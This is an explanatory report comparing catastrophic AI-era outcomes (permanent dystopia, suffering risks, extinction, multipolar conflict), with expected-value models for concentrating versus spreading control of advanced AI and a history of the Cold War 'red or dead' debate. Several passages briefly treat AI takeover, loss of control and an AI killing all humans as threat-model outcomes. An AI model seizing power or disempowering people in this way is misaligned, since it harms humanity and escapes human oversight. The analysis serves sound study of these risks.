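# Permanent Dystopia, Human Extinction and Disorderly Conflict: Which Is Worst, and What That Implies for Who Should Hold Advanced AI

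## The outcomes being compared

People who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence disagree about which outcome would be worst. They mostly debate four: a permanent dystopia, suffering on a cosmic scale, human extinction, and violent disorder among many actors armed with AI. How these are ranked affects who should control the most powerful systems. People who most fear tyranny have a reason to spread control widely, but those more worried about extinction may prefer to give it to one trusted actor.

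The developer of an AI system that can do the work of a large research institute, weapons research included, could hand it to a single authority, which would run it in guarded data centres and decide who may use it. Or the developer could publish it, and thousands of companies, governments and private people would run their own copies. In his TED talk *The Narrow Path*, the technology critic Tristan Harris (2025) calls these arrangements "Lock It Down" and "Let It Rip" and describes how each could fail. Under the first, a few holders could use the system for surveillance and control, which leads to dystopia. Under the second, the thousands of holders would include fraudsters, hackers and people willing to misuse biology, which leads to chaos. Harris calls both failures probable but gives no figures. He also points out that both assume people can control the AI. If they cannot, either arrangement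 could lead to rule by machines or human extinction.

### Existential catastrophe

Much of the literature groups the worst outcomes under one term, existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses it for the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the "permanent and drastic destruction of ...". The philosopher Toby Ord shortens this to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats the two definitions as essentially equivalent, because extinction also destroys that potential and Ord uses "humanity" broadly.

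In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts these catastrophes by what gets locked in. Lock-in means that a state of affairs, such as a ruler's hold on power or a set of values, becomes practically impossible to reverse. The world might face extinction, in which no humans remain, unrecoverable collapse, in which civilization is lost for good, or unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives in a terrible form. AI could make dystopian lock-in easier. For example, a regime that relied on AI supporters instead of human ones would have far less cause to worry that their loyalty might waver (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, 2025).

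"Potential" is the difficult word in both definitions. In *The Precipice*, a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Ord described it as the value of the best worlds that humanity could still realistically reach. Greaves tests this description by imagining a dictatorship that takes over the world and has about a 1% chance of falling before humanity dies out. Because the best future is still possible, Ord's description implies that humanity has lost almost none of its potential. Greaves thinks this is wrong because the takeover has moved nearly all the probability from good futures to bad ones.

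The alternative is to define the catastrophe by lost expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Let $E$ be the expected value of humanity's future now, $E_C$ its expected value if event $C$ happened, and $E_X$ its expected value if humanity went painlessly extinct at once. Then $C$ is an existential catastrophe if

$$E - E_C > \alpha\,(E - E_X),$$

where $\alpha$ is some large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% but would also accept 50%. If extinction counts as 0, the condition reduces to $E_C < (1-\alpha)E$.

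To take an example with invented numbers, suppose the best possible future is worth 1 and the expected value before the dictatorship took over was 0.4. The dictatorship has a 99% chance of lasting, which would make the future worth 0.02, and a 1% chance of falling, which would return the expected value to 0.4. The expected value after the takeover is then 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.4, or about 0.024. This is less than a tenth of 0.4, so the takeover qualifies even at the strict threshold.

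Greaves adds a case in which AI has made a dictatorship permanent but only its inner circle knows, and a resistance movement remains hopeful. A dystopia can therefore be permanent while the public rationally expects it to end. When the public learns the truth, its expectations for the future fall sharply, although nothing in the world has become worse that day. For this reason, Greaves prefers to ask what an event would cause rather than what it would reveal.

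Greaves defines an existential catastrophe as anything about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. Greaves concedes that some people do not think extinction is very bad, including those whose ethics prioritizes preventing suffering. They would need a different standard, though they would probably still count a permanent totalitarian takeover as an existential catastrophe. The term groups the candidates for the worst outcome without ranking them.

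### The four outcomes

**Human extinction** is the end of the human lineage, including any descendant species and any people who exist as software. **Total extinction** is the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth, including AI. An AI that killed every human and then built its own civilization would cause human extinction but not total extinction. An AI takeover might not cause even human extinction, since people could survive with no power over what happens.

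How bad that would be depends partly on the successor. Greaves argues that replacement by beings with intelligence and sentience like ours need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Even an AI that felt nothing might create large numbers of beings with good lives. Ord similarly includes "our rightful heirs" in humanity, provided they could achieve one of the best futures open to us. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, assumes that the permanent and unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe, but accepts that this is open to question.

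**Permanent dystopia** is a civilization that survives but is stuck for good in a form with little, no or negative value. It differs from extinction in that somebody is still there, and from an ordinary tyranny in that no recovery follows. Ord divides such worlds by how many of their inhabitants want them, and a topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, gives an example of each:

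- *Undesired dystopia.* Nobody wants it. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system, but no one can safely be the first to stop.
- *Enforced dystopia.* A few people want it and impose it on the rest, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. North Korea is arguably a stable local example.
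- *Desired dystopia.* Most of its inhabitants want it. Bostrom imagined a dazzling civilization of digital minds in which nothing is conscious, either because computers cannot host experience or because competition has weeded it out. If wellbeing requires consciousness, nobody there has a life that goes well or badly.

Spreading power out is a defence against some dystopias but could lead to others. An enforced dystopia needs someone powerful enough to impose it, so people who distrust concentrated power naturally fear it. An undesired dystopia could arise without a tyrant, through rivalry among thousands of actors who cannot coordinate. Bostrom's unconscious world could come about the same way.

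Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* defines **s-risks** (suffering risks) as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", whether through accident, malice or natural processes. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, instead sets the threshold at suffering that vastly exceeds all that Earth has seen so far. It classes s-risks as existential risks under Bostrom's original definition, since a future full of agony has lost most of its potential.

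An s-risk differs from a dystopia in scale and in who suffers. A cruel regime over a few billion people might last for centuries and still be too small to count as an s-risk, and the victims of an s-risk could be animals or digital minds while humans live well. An s-risk could also happen after human extinction, if an AI that outlived us caused it. It also need not be permanent. Greaves describes a sadist who creates more tortured people in this century than will ever live after 2200. Life then returns to normal. The loss of value could match that of extinction, but a definition of existential catastrophe that requires permanence would exclude this case.

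**Disorderly multipolar conflict** is violent or destructive rivalry among many actors with powerful AI, with no authority able to stop it. Unlike the other three outcomes, which are lasting states, it is a process that could end in several ways. The fighting might stop and leave a world that recovers, or it might lead to unrecoverable collapse or extinction. One side might also win and rule everyone else, producing the tyranny that spreading AI among many actors was meant to prevent. How bad the conflict is depends on the damage it does and the odds of each ending.

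### Concentration and diffusion

Concentration means that one or a few actors control the most powerful AI, and diffusion means that many do. The extremes are a single world authority and a model on every laptop. Intermediate cases include a dozen rival states, a handful of licensed companies, and a public system whose owner can still switch it off. Control can also be diffuse at one level and concentrated at another. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs describe a developer that offers its systems to everyone and captures almost all the economic benefit. Hardware production is already concentrated. They report that Nvidia took 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors.

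Neither arrangement is itself one of the four outcomes. For Stead and Hobbs, concentration becomes an extreme risk only when three things happen together: AI gives a small group great power, the group uses it to severely disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. If a single authority used its power sparingly and others could still remove it, power would be highly concentrated, but the result would not be a dystopia. Likewise, thousands of holders of AI might trade and compete for decades without a war.

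### A scale from 0 to 1

To compare the outcomes, this report uses a scale on which a flourishing long future counts as 1 and an empty future as 0. The number a person gives to any other outcome is its value weight, which is negative for a world with more misery than good. The scale resembles the one in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), which values a future as a share of the best feasible one. He and his co-author Fin Moorhouse place that best feasible future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, a shorter statement of the argument from the same publisher, Forethought, puts near-term extinction at 0.

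By convention, a future with nothing in it has a value of 0. This does not imply that extinction is harmless, because the deaths of the people alive at the time are a further loss. Human extinction also need not have a value of exactly 0 if a worthwhile AI civilization follows, although MacAskill treats both extinction and misaligned AI takeover as futures of roughly zero value.

Ranking the outcomes is not enough to guide a choice, as MacAskill's illustration shows. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century, and a surviving civilization can expect 10% of the best feasible value. Removing every threat to survival would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02, while making the surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, which is 36 times as much. If survivors could instead expect 90% of the best feasible value, removing the threats would add 0.18 and perfecting the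 future only 0.08, so the priority would flip. The ranking is the same in both cases (the best future beats the expected one, which beats extinction), but the differences in value between the outcomes change.

The same holds for dystopia. Two people may agree that a particular dystopia is better than extinction and worse than a flourishing future, yet one gives it 0.1 and the other 0.7. If they could choose between that dystopia for certain and a coin toss between flourishing and extinction, which is worth 0.5, the first should take the toss and the second should refuse it. The same reasoning with realistic odds gives a break-even weight for dystopia, at which concentration and diffusion are equally good.

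Some would reject the single scale. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as a family of endpoints and describes futures by biological survival, civilizational capacity and meaningful agency, which need not be measurable on the same scale. People who think freedom and survival cannot be traded against each other will find any single weight arbitrary. But they still have to choose between arrangements, and accepting more risk to freedom in order to protect survival, or the reverse, is a trade even if no one puts a number on it.

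### Two hard cases

A world government run with AI could give everyone health, long life and entertainment while making it permanently impossible to vote it out, leave it or change it. This would be extreme power concentration under Stead and Hobbs's definition, which depends on entrenched disempowerment regardless of how comfortable people are. It would not fit Greaves's example of a totalitarian catastrophe, in which most people live in very low-welfare conditions. A classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest total wellbeing, could still call this comfortable world a dystopia for a reason unrelated to freedom. According to the EA Forum page, even a world where everyone lived like today's most privileged people might forgo most of the achievable value.

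The choice between lost potential and lost expected value matters here too. If the comfortable world is secure and worth 0.06, the value of the best future still open to humanity has fallen from 1 to 0.06, which is a catastrophe by the first measure. But someone who shares MacAskill's illustrative figures expected only 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08, beforehand, and so has lost a quarter of the expected value, well short of either of Greaves's thresholds. Whether such a world counts as a dystopia depends on the weight, so people who disagree about it should compare their weights before they argue over the label.

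Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) classes a conventional world war, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, as endurable, meaning extremely horrible but something from which humanity could eventually recover. By that reasoning, even a war that killed 90% of humanity, more than seven billion people, would be an existential catastrophe only if recovery failed. Under Greaves's formula, if recovery would fully restore humanity's earlier prospects and failure would be worth roughly nothing, the war qualifies at the 90% threshold when the chance of recovery is below 10%, and at the 50% threshold when it is below 50%.

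History is only a weak guide to the chance of recovery. Ord notes that the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans, and perhaps one in ten people worldwide, without causing civilization to collapse. A war that left one person in ten alive would be a far harsher test. Even if recovery were certain, someone who counts only the long future might rate the war almost as high as peace, while someone who gives great weight to the seven billion dead would rate it far lower.

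## How a ranking of outcomes decides between concentrated and spread-out AI power

Choosing between concentration and diffusion takes two sets of numbers: the value weight of each outcome, and its probability under each arrangement. Together they give the expected value of each arrangement. If $p_C(i)$ and $p_D(i)$ are the probabilities of outcome $i$ under concentration and diffusion, and $w_i$ is its value weight, then

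$$EV_C - EV_D = \sum_i \big(p_C(i) - p_D(i)\big)\,w_i.$$

Concentration is the better choice when this difference is above zero.

An outcome that is equally likely whether AI power is concentrated or spread out does not affect the choice between them, however terrible it is. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) judges AI strategies by four risks: loss of control, misuse, war and authoritarian lock-in. It treats loss of control as the default outcome of building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in the near term, and extinction as the likely result. Someone who agrees has good reason to fear superintelligence, but that is a reason to prefer one arrangement only if it makes loss of control less likely than the other does.

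Using a 0-to-1 scale does not bias the comparison, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, does not change which arrangement ranks higher. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) uses this property to simplify its model. With the ends of the scale fixed, the moral disagreement is entirely about the weights of the other outcomes.

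### A worked example

The forecasts in this table are invented. They leave out s-risks, which would need a row of their own.

| Outcome | Probability under concentration | Probability under diffusion | Value weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good future | 75% | 65% | 1 |
| Permanent dystopia | 20% | 5% | $w_d$ |
| Human extinction | 5% | 10% | 0 |
| Disorderly conflict | 0% | 20% | $w_m$ |

Concentration is worth 0.75 + 0.20$w_d$, and diffusion is worth 0.65 + 0.05$w_d$ + 0.20$w_m$. Suppose that the weight of disorder, $w_m$, is 0.8, because most such conflicts end and the world recovers. Diffusion's 20% chance of disorder is then worth 0.16, which is 0.06 more than the 0.10 that concentration gains from its better chance of a good future. Concentration's chance of dystopia is 15 percentage points higher, so concentration is better overall only if the weight of dystopia, $w_d$, is more than 0.06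 / 0.15, or 0.4.

A higher chance of dystopia can count in favour of concentrating AI power. Probabilities must add up to 100%, so a higher chance of dystopia means a lower chance of some other outcome. If dystopia is better than extinction, moving probability from extinction to dystopia is an improvement.

Now suppose disorder is worth only 0.3, perhaps because it often ends in collapse. The 20% chance of disorder is then worth 0.06, and concentration is ahead by 0.04 before counting dystopia. Concentration stays ahead unless dystopia is worth less than about −0.27, which is clearly worse than extinction. Two people could therefore accept every forecast in the table, agree that dystopia is worth 0.1, and still make opposite choices because one rates disorder at 0.8 and the other at 0.3.

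The general formula for the break-even weight of dystopia is

$$w_d^* = \frac{(g_D - g_C) + (m_D - m_C)\,w_m}{d_C - d_D},$$

where $g$, $d$ and $m$ are the probabilities of a good future, dystopia and disorder under each arrangement. Concentration wins when $w_d$ is above $w_d^*$, provided that concentration makes dystopia likelier. If diffusion makes it likelier, concentration wins below the threshold instead.

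### When the weights decide and when the forecasts do

Changing the forecasts can move the threshold as much as changing the weights. If the weight of disorder is 0.8 again, but diffusion's extinction risk rises from 10% to 20% and its chance of a good future falls to 55%, the break-even weight for dystopia falls from 0.4 to about −0.27. This is the same drop as when the weight of disorder fell from 0.8 to 0.3, because each change lowers the value of diffusion by 0.10.

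The next table varies the extinction risk under diffusion, and the chance of a good future falls by as much as that risk rises. Concentration is better when dystopia is worth more than the figure shown.

| Extinction risk under diffusion | Break-even weight if disorder is worth 0.8 | Break-even weight if disorder is worth 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.93 | 0.27 |
| 10% | 0.40 | −0.27 |
| 20% | −0.27 | −0.93 |
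| 40% | −1.60 | −2.27 |

When people's forecasts are close, only their weights can explain why they choose differently. Weights are especially likely to matter when they differ in sign. At a threshold of −0.27, someone who rates dystopia at 0.2 picks concentration, while someone who rates it at −0.5 picks diffusion. The weight on dystopia rarely exceeds 1 but has no lower limit. With disorder at 0.8, a person who rates dystopia at −4 would choose diffusion even if it offered no chance of a good future and a 75% chance of extinction. Concentration would be worth −0.05 to this person, and diffusion −0.04.

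When people's forecasts differ many-fold, the forecasts determine whether they choose concentration or diffusion. Suppose two people both rate disorder at 0.8, but one puts extinction under diffusion at 2% and the other at 40%. The first will choose diffusion unless dystopia is worth more than 0.93, and the second will choose concentration unless dystopia is worth less than −1.6. If they give dystopia the same value, they will still disagree as long as that value lies between those figures. That range includes nearly everyone who thinks dystopia is better than extinction, and many who think it is somewhat worse.

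An extreme weight on one outcome also makes the forecast of that outcome more important. The person who rates dystopia at −4 hardly needs to know the chance of extinction, but has to be right that concentration makes dystopia more likely. If diffusion also led to dystopia 20% of the time, dystopia would count equally against both arrangements, and the choice would depend on the other outcomes.

### The Strong World Government case

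The example assumes a good future is equally good under both arrangements, but a single authority might also make good futures somewhat worse. If a good future under concentration were worth 0.95 instead of 1, the break-even weight in the original example would rise from 0.4 to 0.65.

The philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi describe a thought experiment about this kind of loss in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). Advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone on Earth, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. A world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would lower the value of civilization by 5% at all future times.

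To analyse such choices, MacAskill and Assadi split an action's impact into two parts. Let $P$ be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and $K$ the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript $x$ marks the action, and $b$ marks a baseline in which the actor wastes the money or time. If catastrophe is worth nothing, the action's impact is $P_xK_x - P_bK_b$. Adding and subtracting $P_xK_b$ gives

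$$\Delta EV_x = (P_x - P_b)\,K_b + P_x\,(K_x - K_b).$$

The first term, the existential impact, is the value the action adds by making survival more likely, and the other, the trajectory impact, is the value it adds by improving the future if humanity survives.

The world government's existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × $K_b$, a gain of 1% of the value of the surviving future. Its trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95$K_b$ − $K_b$), a loss of 5%, so overall the government makes things worse by 4%. This holds whether the future would be magnificent or mediocre, provided its value is positive, but it depends on the extinction risk being small. The two options break even at a risk of 5%. If bioterrorism had a 10% chance of ending humanity, a government that removed the danger with the same 5% loss would be worth forming.

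The same split can be applied to the invented example. If disorder is worth 0.8 and dystopia is worth its break-even weight of 0.4, both arrangements are worth 0.83. If only extinction counts as a catastrophe, switching from diffusion to concentration raises the chance of survival from 90% to 95%, which adds about 0.046. It also lowers the average value of a surviving future from 0.92 to 0.87, which subtracts the same amount.

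The gain from survival may be smaller than it looks, because worlds headed for catastrophe may also be worse run than average. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* illustrates this with a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The expected value of survival is 19% of the best feasible value if the world is well run and 1% if it is badly run. The risk of catastrophe is 2% in the first case and 38% in the second. Before anyone knows which kind of world it is, the expected value of survival is 10%. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, and the expected value falls to 1.9%, about a fifth of the original estimate. Someone deciding whether to concentrate AI in order to prevent extinction should therefore ask what the world would be like in the cases where concentration prevented it.

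The correlation could also run the other way. If a given amount of computing supports far more capable AI than expected, dangerous systems will arrive sooner, but the best future will also be better. Forethought considers this argument weaker, though it calls the question debatable.

### Maxipok

*Beyond Existential Risk* uses the world government case to argue against Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that we should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Maxipok is broader than his earlier claim that, for risk-neutral classical utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". A 5% loss of value is too small to count as an existential catastrophe, so Maxipok favours the world government even though its expected value is lower.

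Maxipok works well when every outcome is worth either 0 or 1, because minimizing the chance of catastrophe then also maximizes expected value. Outcomes with values in between cause problems. Suppose that a weight of 0.8 for disorder means an 80% chance of full recovery and a 20% chance of permanent collapse. If dystopia counts as a catastrophe, the total risk in the original example is 25% under concentration and 19% under diffusion, so Maxipok favours diffusion. If dystopia does not count, the risks are 5% and 14%, so Maxipok favours concentration.

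The answer therefore depends on the threshold for catastrophe. A dystopia worth 0.4, in a world whose expected value was 0.83, is a catastrophe by Greaves's 50% standard but not by the 90% one. If the dystopia is worth 0.4, the two arrangements are equally good, so under Maxipok the choice between them would depend only on the definition of catastrophe. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* sets a far lower threshold, counting an outcome as nearly worthless only if it is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. By that standard, a dystopia that kept 2% of the best feasible value would not be a catastrophe.

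### Is the value of the future all or nothing?

Bostrom has said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones. MacAskill and Assadi call a strong version of this idea Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, almost all the probability lies either close to zero value or in one high-value cluster, and nothing people do can move the future to a point in between. If this were true, the only way to make a large difference would be to move probability from the low cluster to the high one. MacAskill and Assadi examine several reasons for believing it and reject them all.

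One objection is that any decent civilization might improve until it came close to the best possible future. On this view, a society good enough to reach 1% of the possible value would go on to reach perhaps 90%. Extremely rich people also run out of ways to benefit themselves, so even those with weak moral motives might end up spending most of their wealth on doing good. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it to keep the same goals. People who spend their fortunes on moral aims could have mistaken ones and, for example, fill the galaxy with temples to their favourite god.

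Futures might also not fall into two clusters because goodness might have a ceiling but no matching floor. Few people would trade a society of a hundred billion wonderfully happy and free people, at peace on a restored Earth, for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. If such a society is already near the ceiling, most futures in which humanity survives might be close to the best. But there seems to be no similar limit on badness, since a hell ten times larger is plausibly about ten times worse. Bad lock-ins could then take any value from zero downwards.

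This asymmetry can also count against survival. There are roughly $10^{22}$ star systems within reach. If one solar system is enough to reach the ceiling on value, a hell that used all of them would be more than $10^{22}$ times as bad as the best future is good. Anyone who put the chance of such a hell above about one in $10^{22}$ would have to regard humanity's survival as bad in expectation, so maxipok could not be the right rule for them.

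The last reason is that the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than almost any other likely use. A civilization that did not aim for it would then achieve almost none of the value it could have. The evidence is mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their next most intense one. But the perceived strength of light, sound and weight grows only with the logarithm of the stimulus, which suggests that the extremes of feeling may be closer together. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

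Even if the best use of resources were that much better, different groups might control different parts of space, and only some of them would pursue that use. The value of the future would then rise smoothly with the share of space those groups held. A small shift in who holds power before space settlement could therefore change that value slightly, without preventing any catastrophe. This is the strongest objection to Dichotomy because it does not depend on which theory of value is correct.

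MacAskill and Assadi also argue that someone who gives some credence to Dichotomy and some to a smooth spread of values should give substantial probability to outcomes of middling value. They admit that this argument is too quick, because the best futures might be so much better if Dichotomy is true that this possibility dominates the average. Philosophers have not agreed on how to compare value across moral theories, so it remains unclear whether this objection succeeds.

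MacAskill and Assadi recommend replacing Maxipok with work on "grand challenges", events in which decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Their suggestions include delaying irreversible decisions and spreading power within the institutions that will govern artificial general intelligence, so that no single country or company dominates. On the 0-to-1 scale, such a reform could be worthwhile even if it didn't change the risk of extinction.

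### How bad are most lock-ins?

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt replied on the EA Forum that Maxipok is a heuristic and should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules people might follow (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*). MacAskill and Assadi replaced it with the much stronger claim that, in the highest-stakes decisions, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at preventing catastrophe. To defend that claim, they would need an equally strong form of Dichotomy, which Cotton-Barratt also finds implausible.

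Cotton-Barratt suggests a weaker version, in which most lock-ins that predictably move humanity away from the best futures would leave it with less than 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. These lock-ins would count as existential catastrophes, so Maxipok would already require avoiding them. If this is correct, the world government is an unusual case. A government that locked in authoritarian control would more typically destroy over 90% of the future's value, and both Maxipok and a comparison of expected values would rule it out.

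Cotton-Barratt allows exceptions, such as a universe split evenly between a civilization that uses its half well and one that does not. The weaker claim rests on intuition, and the world government case on an assumed 5%, so neither shows how bad a typical lock-in would be. In the original example, with disorder at 0.8, someone who expected the locked-in order to keep 95% of the value should choose concentration by a margin of about 0.08, while someone who expected it to keep only 5% should choose diffusion by about 0.05.

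Maxipok also has the practical advantage that rival governments can agree not to end the world far more easily than they can agree on which values or institutions should last. A rule that requires them to improve the lock-in as well as prevent catastrophe gives them more to fight over. Cotton-Barratt adds that showing Maxipok sometimes fails is not enough to justify dropping it, because critics would also need practical guidance for finding better actions and evidence that people who followed that guidance would do better.

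A commenter on Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, objects that Maxipok assumes people know how to reduce existential risk. Some think slowing AI down would reduce it, while others think careful developers should press ahead and solve alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend) before reckless ones build something dangerous. The commenter concludes that most other discussion is meaningless until people know which is right. But uncertain forecasts can still guide a choice. Someone who thinks the extinction risk under diffusion is equally likely to be 2% or 40% can use the average, 21%. With disorder at 0.8, the break-even weight for dystopia is then about −0.33, so they should choose concentration unless they think dystopia is considerably worse than extinction.

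## The Cold War argument over nuclear war and world tyranny

Western philosophers and politicians had a similar argument about nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Keeping the weapons risked a war that could end humanity, and giving them up risked a Soviet victory that could end freedom. The slogans "better red than dead" and "better dead than red" summed up the two sides. The earliest political use of "better red than dead" recorded in Word Histories' *‘better red than dead’* (2018) is in an American newspaper report of July 1958, which applied the phrase to the Socialists' campaign in a West German state election. "Better dead than red" appeared in 1930 in a magazine's joke about a factory owner who vetted workers for dangerous ideas, and again in September 1959 at a Chicago rally against the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev.

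The slogans rank two outcomes and leave out how likely each is. McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, observes that every actual policy carried some risk of both Soviet rule and nuclear war, so none offered a straight choice between them.

### Russell and Hook

In 1958 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell and the American philosopher Sidney Hook argued in *The New Leader*, an American magazine, about whether human extinction or world tyranny would be worse. Hook began in April with "Foreign Policy for Survival", Russell replied in May, and they continued the exchange in July. In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, Russell recalled that Hook thought human extinction would be better than Russian rule of the world.

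Russell set out his side at greater length in *Has Man a Future?* (1961). It rests on four premises:

- A nuclear war could end the human species (a forecast).
- Tyrannies eventually reform or fall, so a Communist world could improve in later generations (a forecast).
- A world without people cannot improve (true by definition).
- A bad world that may recover is better than an empty one (a value judgement).

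As an example of recovery, Russell pointed to the Mongols, who went from the horrible Genghis Khan to the admirable Kublai Khan with only a generation between them. He later admitted that Hook could have found many counterexamples, and that his own appeal to hope was "not a logical argument".

The argument does not require Soviet rule to be tolerable. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a lasting tyranny −0.3, and a world that threw off the tyranny 0.8. A Soviet victory is then better than extinction if the chance of recovery is above about 27%. Someone who agreed with Russell about the value of every outcome but put the chance of recovery at 10% should side with Hook.

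Russell (1961), in *Has Man a Future?*, also denied that a nuclear war could save freedom. Such a war might kill everyone or leave a few scattered bands of plunderers. At best, it would produce harsh governments that rationed every necessity, which the American strategist Herman Kahn called "disaster socialism". People who died in a nuclear war could not expect their deaths to help others become free, unlike Patrick Henry, the American revolutionary who demanded liberty or death.

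Hook agreed with Russell that extinction would be terrible, but denied that survival justified every sacrifice. In *The Cold War and the West* (1962), he compared people who put survival first with passengers who think anything is permitted in the rush for the lifeboats. He also attacked Russell's forecast that tyranny would pass. Resistance to Hitler had depended partly on countries that were still free or still hostile to him. Hook argued that a Communist government with a monopoly on nuclear weapons could order a community to hand over its resistance fighters or be destroyed, and that the community would obey for the same reasons that had led the West to disarm.

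Hook's other main claim was a forecast about deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. If the Soviet leaders believed that the West would rather risk death than surrender, they would not force it to choose, and it would escape both war and domination. Hook warned that if the West disarmed without a Soviet agreement to do the same, it might become "both Red and Dead." He thought the balance of terror could hold until the two sides agreed on disarmament with inspections. He called people who wanted to disarm unilaterally, but were not pacifists, muddleheaded in their forecast and immoral in their values.

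If Hook was right that deterrence made both extinction and Communism less likely, it hardly mattered which was worse, because even someone who thought extinction far worse should have supported deterrence. Russell disagreed mainly because he expected deterrence to fail. American bombers had already set off towards Russia because radar operators mistook flocks of birds, and once the moon, for Soviet missiles. The risk of war in any one month was small, but he thought war was almost certain over a long cold war. He gave no figure, but at a constant 1% a year, the chance of at least one war would be about 39% over 50 years and 63% over a century.

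Others objected to anyone making this choice for humanity. Worldview's *To the Summit—Reluctantly*, an editorial in an American ethics journal, reports the philosopher Hannah Arendt's view that a man may choose between liberty and death for himself but not for the whole human race. The writer Irving Kristol asked whether having no world could ever be better than having certain worlds. In a letter to *The Spectator*, Wrigley (1958) answered that liberty and every other value presuppose living people. It follows that a war that killed everyone could not serve liberty, but not that every inhabited world is better than an empty one, because a world full of misery could still be worse than nothing.

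McMahan adds that a person who cares about liberty should care about those who would rather live under Soviet rule than die. A nuclear war would override their choice, whereas people who preferred death to submission could still refuse to submit under Soviet rule. Citizens may also be willing to risk their own lives for their country without being willing to risk everyone's, since most people who accept such a risk expect others to survive.

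### Russell's change of mind

Russell had earlier held a view close to Hook's. In October 1945 he wrote that he would prefer a war fought with atomic bombs to world domination by a government as evil as the Nazis. According to *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy* (Lackey, 1984), he spent the next three years calling on the West to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. He argued on utilitarian grounds that a war soon, while only one side had atomic bombs, would do less harm than a later war between two nuclear powers.

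This case depended on the war being short, but Russell overestimated American strength. The United States had nine atomic bombs in 1946 and no more than fifty in 1948. A military report in 1949 concluded that even a hundred accurately placed bombs could not stop the Red Army from moving west. Lackey thinks a preventive war in 1948 would have led to a massacre in Russia and a Soviet occupation of continental Western Europe, the outcome Russell most wanted to avoid.

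By 1958 both sides had hydrogen bombs. Russell told an interviewer in 1959 that he would have carried out his earlier threat, but added that the first atomic bombs were not nearly as bad as the modern ones. His view of tyranny may have softened too, but the change in weapons is enough to explain the reversal. In 1945 he was comparing tyranny with a destructive war that most of humanity would survive, and in 1958 with possible human extinction.

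### Jaspers on the bomb and total rule

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers made his own comparison in a 1958 book, published in English as *The Future of Mankind*. He treated the atom bomb and totalitarian rule as equal dangers, since the bomb could end human life and total rule could end any life worth living. He thought people could in some circumstances be right to risk survival for freedom, but he did not recommend war. He thought humanity had to overcome both dangers together, which would take a moral change in individuals as well as new treaties.

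Jaspers's view that total rule would end a life worth living is a value judgement. It suggests giving total rule a value weight near 0, though Jaspers did not use numbers. If the weight is exactly 0, the best policy is the one with the lowest combined chance of either disaster. But his judgement does not settle whether total rule would last. Anyone who expected it to pass, as Russell did, would have to give it a higher weight.

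### Kavka's rule for choosing between disasters

The American philosopher Gregory Kavka also recommended minimizing the combined chance of disaster, but he did not assume that the disasters were equally bad. He accepted that nuclear war was worse than Soviet domination. He treated the choice as between a smaller risk of nuclear war, if the United States kept its weapons, and a greater risk of Soviet domination, if it gave them up.

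Comparing expected values requires numbers that nobody had. Kavka (1987), in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, allows for high-stakes situations in which reliable expected utilities cannot be calculated. Another method, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. If disarmament removed the danger of all-out war, maximin would require it even if deterrence had only a one-in-a-million chance of failing.

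Kavka's alternative, the Disaster Avoidance Principle, applies when people trust their ranking of the outcomes and of the probabilities but have no reliable figures for either. They should then choose the option with the lowest chance of any disaster. Kavka defended deterrence by combining this rule with a forecast that nuclear war under deterrence was less likely than Soviet domination under disarmament. The rule resembles Maxipok, which also aims to make disaster as unlikely as possible.

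McMahan replies that the forecast is not enough, because each policy could lead to either disaster. These invented figures show how the argument could fail:

| | Deterrence | Unilateral disarmament |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 5% | 1% |
| Soviet domination | 4% | 7% |
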